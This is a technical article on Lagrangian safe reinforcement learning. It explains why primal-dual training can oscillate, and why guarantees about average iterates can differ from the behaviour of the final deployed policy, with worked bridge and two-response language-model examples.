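# Average-iterate and last-iterate constraint satisfaction in Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning

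## Constrained reinforcement learning and the policy that gets deployed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Constrained reinforcement learning, a large part of what researchers call safe reinforcement learning, adds a cost and a limit on it. For example, a drone that relays phone traffic should serve many users without running its battery flat, and a chatbot should be helpful without giving harmful answers. A common way to train such systems is the Lagrangian method, which penalises the cost and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, raising it when the program is over the limit and lowering it when the program is under. Most theorems about the method concern an average over all the versions of the program from training, but engineers normally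 deploy only the final version.

### Reward, cost and limit

A policy, written π, is the program's rule for acting. In each state s (the situation the program is in) it assigns a probability π(a|s) to every available action a. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state; a stochastic, or random, policy spreads it out. One run from start to finish is an episode. Every step t of an episode yields a reward r(s_t, a_t) and a cost c(s_t, a_t), and the expected reward and expected cost are their totals, averaged over all the episodes that chance could produce:

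J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later steps less weight. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward, one or more costs, and a limit d for each cost. The task is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

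*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which an agent must cross a grid from left to right over one of two bridges. The agent loses one point for every step away from the goal and gains ten for arriving. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, and the constraint is that the agent must avoid that bridge with 99% probability. In the notation above, ignoring discounting, crossing the unsafe bridge has cost 1 and the limit is d = 0.01.

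A limit on cost is easier to state than a penalty to subtract from the reward, because the designer has to guess the right penalty. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost of the resulting policy.

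The limit applies only to expected cost, though. An agent that takes the unsafe bridge once in a hundred crossings satisfies the constraint, but that one crossing is still unsafe. When even a single failure is unacceptable, Bista recommends other tools, such as a runtime shield that blocks dangerous actions. Everything below concerns limits on expected cost.

### A price on violation

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as the price of a unit of cost:

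L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Suppose the policy tries to make L large while an opponent sets λ to make it small. Against a policy that exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ for ever and drive L to minus infinity. Against a policy within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π). The max-min problem

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

therefore has the same solution as the original constrained problem.

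The grid can be reduced to a single choice between the bridges. The unsafe bridge has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe one has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is d = 1/2. A policy is one number p, the probability of taking the unsafe bridge, and J_R and J_C both equal p. The best permitted policy is p = 1/2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses the same problem, up to relabelling, for a simulation. The Lagrangian is L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 1/2).

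A saddle point is a pair (π⋆, λ⋆) from which neither side can gain by moving alone:

L(π, λ⋆) ≤ L(π⋆, λ⋆) ≤ L(π⋆, λ) for every π and every λ ≥ 0

In the bridge problem, the saddle point is p = 1/2, λ = 1. When λ = 1, the unsafe bridge is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the safe one, so changing p gains nothing. When p = 1/2, the cost equals the limit, so changing λ has no effect. No other p gives a saddle point; at p = 1, for instance, the opponent gains by raising λ.

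The dual problem reverses the order by first finding the best policy for each multiplier λ, then choosing the multiplier at which that best value is lowest. The dual's value is never below that of the constrained problem. The difference is the duality gap, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. In the bridge problem, the best policy is p = 1 when λ < 1, with value 1 − λ/2, and p = 0 when λ > 1, with value λ/2. The best value is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 1/2, the same as the constrained optimum.

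### When the price is enough, and how high it can go

The usual argument for strong duality requires concavity, but in CMDPs J_R is not a concave function of the policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that strong duality still holds over the set of all stochastic policies, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds. The Slater condition requires some policy π̄ that satisfies the constraint by a positive margin: J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0.

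The proof represents each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair, rather than by its action probabilities. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which together with the Slater condition implies that the duality gap is zero.

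Neural networks cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in each state, the value of the dual problem falls below the true optimum by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They caution that many policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, or its mean and variance, and so cannot closely approximate every policy. The result also assumes a single fixed set of transition probabilities, although the learning algorithm need not know them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds and a policy is judged by its worst case. The duality gap is zero when the bounds coincide but can be positive when they differ.

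The Slater condition also caps the price. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give a short proof. By strong duality the optimal reward J_R(π⋆) equals the largest value of L at the price λ⋆, which is at least the value that π̄ achieves there:

J_R(π⋆) ≥ J_R(π̄) − λ⋆(J_C(π̄) − d) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ⋆ξ

Rearranging gives

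0 ≤ λ⋆ ≤ (J_R(π⋆) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

In the bridge problem, let π̄ be the policy that always uses the safe bridge. Its reward is 0 and its slack ξ is 1/2, so the bound is (1/2 − 0)/(1/2) = 1, which equals λ⋆ in this case. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), and an algorithm can safely restrict λ to the range from 0 to that value. If no policy can satisfy the constraint with much slack, this range includes very large values of λ.

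Ding and colleagues call the condition mild because designers often know a strictly safe policy in advance. Designers can also check the condition by training a policy to minimise cost and ignore reward.

### The basic loop

The primal-dual method searches for the saddle point by moving both sides a little at a time. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. With step size η, each round t has three lines:

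1. Run the policy π_t and estimate its expected cost J_C(π_t).
2. Change the policy a little so as to raise J_R(π) − λ_t J_C(π), which gives π_{t+1}.
3. Set λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d)).

The Lagrange multiplier rises after a round in which the cost exceeded the limit d and falls after a round in which the cost was below d, but it never goes below zero. The second line omits d because it adds the same constant for every policy.

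Three methods for the policy step recur in this literature. Policy gradient adjusts the policy's parameters in a direction estimated from sampled episodes to raise expected return. Natural policy gradient does the same but measures step size by how much the action probabilities change, rather than the parameters. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set factor in one update.

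Adding a constraint to any of these algorithms takes little code. The PPO version that Bista describes estimates how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average in that state, and separately estimates how much more cost it brings. It then trains on the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate.

A different design trains the policy almost to convergence for each value of the Lagrange multiplier before updating the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues analyse this design and note that it can require too much computation to be practical, so a common alternative is to update the policy and the multiplier by a single step each.

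### Why the best policy is often random

Without constraints, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. The bridge problem shows why a cost limit can change this. Its two deterministic policies are "always safe", which earns a reward of 0, and "always unsafe", which incurs twice the permitted cost. The only policy whose expected cost equals the limit chooses between safe and unsafe at random with equal probability.

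An optimal policy need not randomise much. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. For long-run averages, Ross showed in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) that with K constraints, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states. A single safety limit may therefore require randomising in only one state.

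When the solution has to randomize, knowing the optimal multiplier λ⋆ is not enough to find it. Fixing λ at λ⋆ leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem, for which a solver can correctly return a deterministic policy. In the bridge problem, every p from 0 to 1 is optimal at λ = 1, including the one that breaks the limit every time. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, any strategy does equally well, but only the equally random one leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the optimal multiplier is sufficient. The best policy jumps from always unsafe slightly below λ⋆ to always safe slightly above it, which is a large part of why the basic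 loop tends to oscillate.

The best behaviour in one state can also depend on how often the program starts in another. Szepesvári shows this with an example that has two states, left and right, and counts only the first step. From the left state the program can stay, for no reward and no cost, or go right, for reward 1 and cost 1. An episode that starts in the right state has reward 1 and cost −1. The limit on expected cost is 0. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy goes right from there with probability 1/3. If only 60% do, the probability rises to 2/3, because more episodes start on the right and offset the cost of going there.

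Szepesvári takes seriously the objection to random policies that a company may find it hard to explain or reproduce a decision that depended on chance. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, and even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Mixture, average and last iterate

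Training leaves behind a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, π_T. Each is an iterate, as is each pair of policy and multiplier. The last iterate is π_T. The mixture policy π̄_T draws one of the T stored policies at random, each with equal probability, at the start of an episode and follows it until the episode ends. Its expected cost is by construction the average of the individual costs:

J_C(π̄_T) = (1/T) Σ J_C(π_t)

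The same holds for its reward. An average-iterate guarantee is a bound on these averages. Ding and colleagues (2022) state theirs in this form, which with the sign turned to cost reads

(1/T) Σ (J_R(π⋆) − J_R(π_t)) ≤ ε and (1/T) Σ (J_C(π_t) − d) ≤ ε

A last-iterate guarantee puts the bound on the final policy itself: J_R(π_T) ≥ J_R(π⋆) − ε and J_C(π_T) ≤ d + ε.

The difference can be as large as the problem permits. A training run on the bridge problem could alternate between p = 1 and p = 0. After an even number of rounds, the average cost is 1/2, which equals the limit, and the average reward is 1/2, which is optimal, so the average-iterate guarantee holds with ε = 0. But each iterate either has double the permitted cost or earns nothing, and which comes last depends on when training stops.

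The mixture policy is a valid solution to the bridge problem, since drawing a new policy before each crossing is equivalent to the coin toss in the optimal policy. However, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that it requires storing every intermediate policy and satisfies the constraint only in expectation over the draw, so a single drawn policy may violate the limit badly. In the bridge problem, someone who draws once and keeps the result has a one-in-two chance of deploying the policy that always takes the unsafe bridge. Lu and colleagues say that people normally use the final policy instead.

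Averaging the parameters of the stored networks doesn't solve this problem, because the averaged network's cost need not equal the average of the networks' costs. Averaging action probabilities in each state also fails when episodes have several steps, because the averaged policy visits different states and its cost can therefore differ from the average. One can average occupancy measures and derive a single policy from the result, but this requires a table with an entry for every state-action pair.

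### Language models in the same frame

Developers train chatbots with the same methods. The prompt x is the state, the model's whole response y is the action, and the episode ends after that action, so no discounting is needed. The policy π(y|x) is the language model, which is stochastic by design. A reward model, which is a second network trained on human judgements, gives the response a score r(x, y) for helpfulness, and a cost model gives it a score c(x, y) for harmfulness.

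One more ingredient is standard. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a KL penalty charges the new model for moving its distribution of responses away from the old one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With a coefficient β > 0 for the charge, the objective and the constraint are

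J_R(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

J_C(π) = E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

and the Lagrangian and the three-line loop carry over unchanged. Safe RLHF, to which a later section is devoted, trains a language model in this way.

Besides preserving fluent text, the KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique at each fixed multiplier λ. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β). It changes smoothly with λ, whereas the optimal policy in the bridge problem jumps from one extreme to the other. But a network trained in small steps while λ keeps changing may not be close to the optimal policy for the current λ.

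The expectation in J_C runs over prompts as well as responses, so, as in the two-state example, harmless answers to ordinary questions can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones. Whether a policy counts as "safe" therefore depends on the mix of prompts in training. Averaging over iterates would add a second layer of averaging. To run the mixture policy, a company would have to keep every checkpoint of a very large model and draw one at random for each conversation. Releasing a single checkpoint, usually the last or close to it, is much simpler. Assessing a claim that a Lagrangian method satisfies its constraint therefore requires knowing which of these policies the guarantee covers and which one is deployed.

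## Small problems worked by hand: why the policy oscillates

In the bridge problem of the previous section, a policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the unsafe bridge, and the saddle point is p = 1/2, λ = 1. That is small enough to follow the primal-dual method round by round. Let u = p − 1/2 be the policy's distance from its optimum and v = λ − 1 the multiplier's. The Lagrangian becomes

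L = 1/2 − uv

A game with a payoff like this, linear in each player's variable when the other's is held fixed, is called bilinear.

### The outward spiral

If both sides use step size η, one round of the basic loop is

u_{t+1} = u_t − ηv_t

v_{t+1} = v_t + ηu_t

Each line is sensible by itself. The policy takes the unsafe bridge less often when the price is above 1, and the price rises when the cost is above the limit. But squaring the two lines and adding them gives

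u_{t+1}² + v_{t+1}² = (1 + η²)(u_t² + v_t²)

so every round takes the pair further from the saddle point, whatever the step size. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the saddle point once in about 63 rounds and ends up 37% further out. With η = 0.01 a turn takes about 628 rounds and adds 3%. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter but never turn it inward.

The spiral stops widening when it meets the edges p = 0 and p = 1. From then on, if the steps are small, the policy swings from always safe to always unsafe and back, while λ moves between roughly 1/2 and 3/2. Lu and colleagues show a similar failure in a simulated constrained problem with two actions, where a natural-policy-gradient version of the loop keeps oscillating.

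The same thing happens with many actions and many constraints. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) writes the policy and the multipliers as vectors x and y with payoff xᵀAy. Each round then multiplies the combined vector by a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues determine what happens after many rounds. Complex eigenvalues make the iterates rotate, and an eigenvalue's size is the factor by which their distance from the saddle point changes per round. For step size α the eigenvalues are 1 ± iασ, one pair for each singular value σ of A. The singular values measure how strongly the two sides affect each other, and in the bridge problem σ = 1. The eigenvalues have size √(1 + α²σ²), which is always above 1.

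### A spring without friction

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz described the method in a 1951 paper for the RAND Corporation, *A Gradient Method For Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, and returned to it in *Gradient Methods for Constrained Maxima* (1956). The Lagrangian in the 1951 paper raises each constraint function to a power slightly different from 1, which makes linear constraints curved without changing the set of permitted points. Hirofumi Uzawa's chapter *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming* presents the Arrow-Hurwicz method for strictly concave objectives, which excludes linear objectives such as the one in the bridge problem.

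Why curvature matters is clearest in a paper from 1987. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, wanted neural networks to minimise a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. They let the step size shrink to zero, which turns the updates into differential equations:

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = g

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the equation of motion of a mass on a spring. The constraint violation g provides the restoring force, and the curvature of the Lagrangian, ∇²f + λ∇²g, acts as friction. If this matrix is positive definite, the motion loses energy and the system settles where the constraint holds. With a quadratic objective and linear constraints, there is always enough friction for the system to settle.

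The bridge problem has no damping, because reward and cost are both linear in p. Its equation of motion is d²u/dt² = −u, which describes an ideal spring that oscillates forever. In continuous time, the policy and multiplier therefore move together in a circle. A training algorithm instead takes finite steps along the tangent to the circle, and each step lands slightly outside it, which produces the spiral.

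Platt and Barr encountered undamped oscillation in one of their applications, recovering a code word from a noisy signal, where the objective was linear. They added a penalty (c/2)g², which damps the oscillation without moving the solution because it is zero wherever the constraint holds. Setting c = 0.2 was enough for both problem sizes they tried, and anything from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, give a general stability test for discrete steps. They approximate the update near a saddle point by a matrix, subtract the identity, and check the eigenvalues of the result. If none is purely imaginary, the saddle point is stable for all sufficiently small steps. In a bilinear game all of them are purely imaginary, so the guarantee does not apply. De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic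 Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, prove that optimistic updates, which a later section covers, converge exponentially fast in these games for any payoff matrix.

### The right price does not pick the policy

The bridge problem is a decision problem with one state and two actions (a two-action bandit). The actions tie at λ = 1, and this tie underlies the scalarisation fallacy and also affects training.

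Suppose the multiplier were frozen at its correct value, 1. The policy update would then be zero everywhere, so a policy that started out always taking the unsafe bridge would keep taking it. The policy changes only while the multiplier differs from 1. On the circle described above, λ is furthest from 1 exactly when the policy passes through p = 1/2, so the policy is changing fastest when it reaches the correct behaviour, and it overshoots.

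Solving for the best policy in every round doesn't stop the oscillation either. The best policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 1, so the multiplier moves up by η/2 in some rounds and down by η/2 in others. If the multiplier's steps shrink towards zero slowly enough that it can still reach 1, λ converges to 1, the correct value, but the policy keeps jumping between the two extremes. The policy may therefore still be oscillating even if the multiplier curve is flat at the end of training.

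The problem persists in longer episodes. Ding and colleagues (2023) rework the two-state example from the previous section with a discount factor of 1/4 instead of counting only the first step. When 7/9 of episodes start in the left state, the unique best policy there is to go right with probability 1/2 and otherwise stay. A solver that returns a deterministic policy for each multiplier would miss this policy, because always going right breaks the limit and always staying gives up reward that the limit allows.

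### Updating one side first

In the loop of the previous section, the new multiplier depends on the cost of the old policy, and the new policy depends on the old multiplier. Such updates are called simultaneous. The alternative is to update one side first and let the other respond to the result, which is called alternating. In the bridge problem this changes one subscript:

u_{t+1} = u_t − ηv_t

v_{t+1} = v_t + ηu_{t+1}

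The quantity u² − ηuv + v² now has the same value after every round. For η below 2, this keeps the pair on an ellipse, so it circles the saddle point without spiraling in or out.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) state in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* that in any unconstrained bilinear game, alternating iterates stay bounded for step sizes up to 2/σ, where σ is the largest singular value, while simultaneous iterates diverge at every step size. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) also reports that plain gradient steps diverge when simultaneous and follow a limit cycle when alternating. Alternation improves the average too. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves an error of order 1/T after T rounds when the game has an equilibrium away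 from the edges, as the bridge problem does. That rate must apply to averages, since the iterates themselves keep circling.

Alternating the updates doesn't have to require extra data. If the engineers update the policy first, they need fresh episodes to evaluate it before updating the multiplier. But they can instead update the multiplier first, from the episodes they already have, and then update the policy using the new multiplier. Both orders have the same eigenvalues, so they are equally stable.

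### Adding a KL penalty

Unlike the bridge problem, language-model training has a KL penalty, which adds curvature on the policy's side. Li and colleagues test this case with an example with one prompt and two possible responses. They score safety as a quantity to keep above zero. In terms of costs, the first response has reward 1 and cost 1, the second has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. The policy is again one number p, the probability of the first response. The reference policy has p = 0.3, and the KL weight is β = 0.05.

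The optimum is the reference policy, p = 0.3. It uses the full cost limit, and any lower p would reduce reward and add a KL penalty. The optimal multiplier is again 1. The best p for a given λ falls sharply as λ rises, from 0.54 at λ = 0.95 to 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.14 at λ = 1.05.

Li and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.6 and compare the plain primal-dual method with an optimistic one. The optimistic method converges to the optimum, and its distance from the optimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The plain method does not converge. They call its behaviour divergent in one place and describe persistent oscillations in another.

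The following stability calculation is not in their paper. It uses the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)), because a natural-gradient step is a simple expression in z. With policy step α and multiplier step η, simultaneous updates are

z_{t+1} = z_t + α(1 − λ_t − β(z_t − z_ref))

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(p_t − 0.3))

where z_ref = ln(0.3/0.7) is the logit of the reference policy. Inside the first bracket, 1 is the extra reward of the risky response, λ_t is its price, and the last term is the pull of the KL penalty back to the reference. Let x = z − z_ref and v = λ − 1. Near the optimum, p changes by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for each unit of the logit, which gives

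x_{t+1} = (1 − αβ)x_t − αv_t

v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.21ηx_t

With both steps at 0.6 these become

x_{t+1} = 0.97x_t − 0.6v_t

v_{t+1} = 0.126x_t + v_t

The determinant of this pair of equations is 0.97 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.126 = 1.0456. The eigenvalues are a complex pair, each with magnitude √1.0456, or about 1.023. The iterates therefore spiral outward by about 2.3% per round, or about 67% per turn of 23 rounds. The KL penalty, which enters through the 0.97, slows this growth but is too weak to stop it.

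Iterating the full equations, without the approximation, confirms this. When the iteration starts from the reference policy with λ = 0.5, the swings grow for two turns until λ hits zero, then settle into a cycle of about 30 rounds. Over the cycle, p ranges from below 1% to about 82% and λ from 0 to about 2.3. This fits both of Li and colleagues' descriptions, because the iterates diverge from the optimum and then oscillate persistently. The average cost over the cycle is slightly below the limit of 0.3, but the current policy's cost exceeds the limit in about 12 of every 30 rounds.

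### Step size and order decide the outcome

For simultaneous updates the determinant is 1 − αβ + 0.21αη. The iterates settle when this is below 1, that is, when

η < β/0.21 ≈ 0.238

The policy's step size α cancels out, so reducing it would not have fixed the plain method, but cutting the multiplier's step from 0.6 to 0.2 would have. Ordinary gradient steps on the logit have the same threshold.

For alternating updates, the determinant is 1 − αβ, which is 0.97 here and does not depend on the multiplier's step. The iterates spiral inward even with both steps at 0.6, though a different instability appears at a multiplier step of about 31. Iterating from the same starting point also gives an inward spiral. After one turn, the multiplier's distance from its optimum has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.35, while with simultaneous updates it has grown to about 0.77.

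A third scheme solves for the best policy before each multiplier step. Near the optimum, each round scales the multiplier's error by 1 − 0.21η/β, so the method settles if η is below 2β/0.21, about 0.476. At η = 0.6, the policy ends up alternating between p ≈ 0.54 and p ≈ 0.06, which average exactly 0.3. In this example, fully optimising the policy is less stable than taking a single alternating step, because the fully optimised policy changes too much in response to each small change in the multiplier.

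| Order of updates | No KL penalty (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.05, both steps 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Spirals out at every step size | Settles if the multiplier step is below 0.238 | Lasting cycle, p from under 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Alternating | Circles | Settles for multiplier steps up to about 31 | Settles |
| Policy solved fully each round | Jumps between p = 0 and p = 1 | Settles if the multiplier step is below 0.476 | Alternates between p ≈ 0.54 and p ≈ 0.06 |

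These conditions describe behaviour close to the optimum, and the first column assumes moderate steps.

In the section with this example, Li and colleagues do not specify the order of updates in the plain method. Their general framework uses the alternating order, computing the multiplier's update from the new policy. But an alternating method would have settled with the step sizes they give, so the failure they report suggests that their baseline updated the policy and multiplier simultaneously. If so, the comparison shows that optimism beats simultaneous updates with a large multiplier step, but not that optimism was necessary, since a smaller multiplier step or alternating updates would also have worked.

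The number 0.21 is the variance of the cost under the optimal policy. The same calculation works for one prompt with any number of responses, and simultaneous natural-gradient updates settle near the optimum when η times that variance is below β. The largest stable multiplier step therefore depends on the units of the cost model. Multiplying all its scores and the limit by ten raises the variance by a factor of 100 and lowers the largest stable step by the same factor.

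### How far the claim about averages reaches

Li and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their example supports. They note that the KL penalty makes the problem strongly concave in the policy (curved by at least a fixed amount in every direction) but leaves it linear in the multiplier. They write that standard methods for such problems "generally admit only average convergence guarantees" and may fail in the last iterate. The lasting cycle shows that the last iterate can fail, but the claim that these methods generally have only average guarantees is too strong. Their supporting example is the bilinear game, which has no KL penalty and so corresponds to the β = 0 column of the table.

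The last iterate can converge even when only one of the two players has a strongly curved objective. Du and Hu's *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2018) shows this for the plain simultaneous method, provided that the matrix coupling the players has full column rank. The convergence is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The rank condition roughly means that every change in the uncurved player's variable must have some effect on the other player. In a constrained problem, changing the multiplier must therefore change what the policy is rewarded for.

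Zhang and colleagues prove a local version for both simultaneous and alternating updates, and their step sizes follow the same pattern as in the two-response example. Let μ be the minimum curvature of the curved side and L a bound on how fast the gradients can change. For simultaneous updates, their bound guarantees convergence only when the step is small compared with μ/L², so a weaker penalty requires a smaller step. For alternating updates, a step of 1/(2L) is enough however small μ is, although a smaller μ still slows convergence.

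These theorems assume smooth functions, but the curvature of the KL penalty grows without bound as the probability of a response approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues' result also covers only starting points near the solution. Neither theorem therefore guarantees convergence when a language model is trained from its reference policy. Li and colleagues' claim still holds in a narrower form. A KL penalty can make the last iterate of the plain method converge, depending on the multiplier's step size, the order of updates and the strength of the penalty.

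### What two-action problems leave out

A two-action problem can refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how often real training runs oscillate. The examples above use exact expected costs. In practice, engineers estimate the cost from a batch of samples, and the estimation error keeps disturbing the policy after it nears the optimum. With alternating updates in Li and colleagues' example, the distance to the optimum shrinks by only about 1.5% per round, so disturbances would take dozens of rounds to fade.

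Sequential problems also have structure that a bandit lacks. Ding and colleagues list three differences between CMDPs and the games for which last-iterate theorems already existed. First, the policy affects which states come next, while the multiplier affects only the payoff. Second, the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy. Third, the best policy depends on where episodes start, so there may be no single policy that is optimal from every state, which rules out proofs that treat each state as a separate small game.

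In a neural network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Several PPO updates between multiplier updates put the policy somewhere between a single step and a full solution. In the two-response example with a multiplier step of 0.6, the policy settles when single policy steps alternate with multiplier updates, but not when each multiplier update follows a full solution for the policy. The number of policy updates per multiplier update may therefore affect stability.

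Some evidence suggests that the order of updates also matters for large networks. Zhang and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated, on the CIFAR-10 image collection. Alternating updates needed fewer iterations than simultaneous ones, and adding optimism helped only the simultaneous version. Those networks had no safety constraint, but if an optimistic method beats a plain baseline in constrained training, part of the gain may likewise come from the baseline's order of updates.

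## Theorems about averages: what they promise and what they hide

In the bridge problem, the policy can swing between safe and unsafe forever while its average cost stays close to the limit. The average stays close because the multiplier keeps a running total of past violations.

### The multiplier as a running total

The multiplier's update is λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d)), where η is the multiplier's step size. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the result, so

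λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d)

Add up T of these inequalities, from the starting value λ_0 to the final value λ_T. Every multiplier in between appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

(1/T) Σ (J_C(π_t) − d) ≤ (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT)

If η = 0.05 and the multiplier goes from 0 to 2 over 1,000 rounds, the average violation is at most 2/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.04. If the multiplier is still 2 after 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.004.

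The derivation assumes nothing about how the policy changes. If the multiplier stays bounded, the long-run average cost is at most the limit, even if the policy never settles. The same holds if the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The inequality also holds for any stretch of training. If the multiplier has the same value at two points in a run, the average cost between them was at or below the limit, so an engineer can check the average from the multiplier's curve. For a single round, the multiplier's rise divided by η bounds the violation of that round's policy, but two readings many rounds apart bound only the average between them. When engineers estimate costs from samples, the inequality bounds the average of the estimates, which can differ from the true average because of sampling error.

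Many algorithms also cap the multiplier, and the inequality can fail in rounds where the cap takes effect. In the bridge problem, the optimal multiplier λ⋆ is 1. With a cap of 1/2, the policy would learn to take the unsafe bridge every time, the multiplier would stay at 1/2, and the average violation would approach 1/2. The cap therefore has to be higher than λ⋆.

### A guarantee for reward as well

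The inequality puts no bound on reward, since a policy that always takes the safe bridge satisfies it and earns nothing. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a bound on both. Their algorithm keeps one adjustable score for every state-action pair and updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp( α/(1 − γ) · (A_R(s, a) − λ_t A_C(s, a)) )

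Here α is the policy's step size, and A_R(s, a) is the extra reward action a brings in state s compared with the policy's average there. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The multiplier follows the usual rule, with a cap of 2/((1 − γ)ξ), twice the largest value λ⋆ can take, where ξ is the margin in the Slater condition.

Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. With |A| actions, α = 2 log|A| and η = (1 − γ)/√T, the guarantee is

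(1/T) Σ (J_R(π⋆) − J_R(π_t)) ≤ 4 / ((1 − γ)²√T)

(1/T) Σ (J_C(π_t) − d) ≤ (1/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T)

The longer 2022 version doubles the multiplier's step, which changes the constants to 7 and 2/ξ + 4ξ but not the rate. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but the discount factor γ matters a great deal. The 2020 bound on the average reward gap reaches 0.1 after 1,600 rounds for one-turn problems, where γ = 0, but takes 16 million rounds when γ = 0.9.

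The proof of the reward bound starts with the policy. Each update raises J_R − λ_t J_C, though not necessarily J_R itself. By tracking the KL divergence between π_t and the optimal policy π⋆, Ding and colleagues show that

(1/T) Σ (J_R(π⋆) − J_R(π_t)) ≤ ε₁ − (1/T) Σ λ_t (J_C(π_t) − d)

where ε₁ = log|A|/(αT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η/(1 − γ)³. The last sum could spoil the bound if the policies were very safe whenever the price was high, because they would then be giving up reward for safety that the limit does not require. The multiplier's own rule prevents this. Squaring the update gives

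λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2ηλ_t(J_C(π_t) − d) + η²(J_C(π_t) − d)²

Summing over all rounds, with λ_0 = 0 and every violation at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, gives

−(1/T) Σ λ_t (J_C(π_t) − d) ≤ η / (2(1 − γ)²)

The reward bound therefore improves as η shrinks, but the violation bound gets worse because it contains a term in 1/(ηT). Choosing η proportional to 1/√T balances the two.

Because the multiplier is capped at C, the proof bounds the average violation v with a different argument from the running total. It first shows that the average reward gap plus Cv is at most some small δ. Exceeding the limit by v can raise the reward by at most λ⋆v, so the reward gap is at least −λ⋆v, and therefore (C − λ⋆)v ≤ δ. Since C is at least 2λ⋆, C − λ⋆ is at least C/2, which gives v ≤ 2δ/C.

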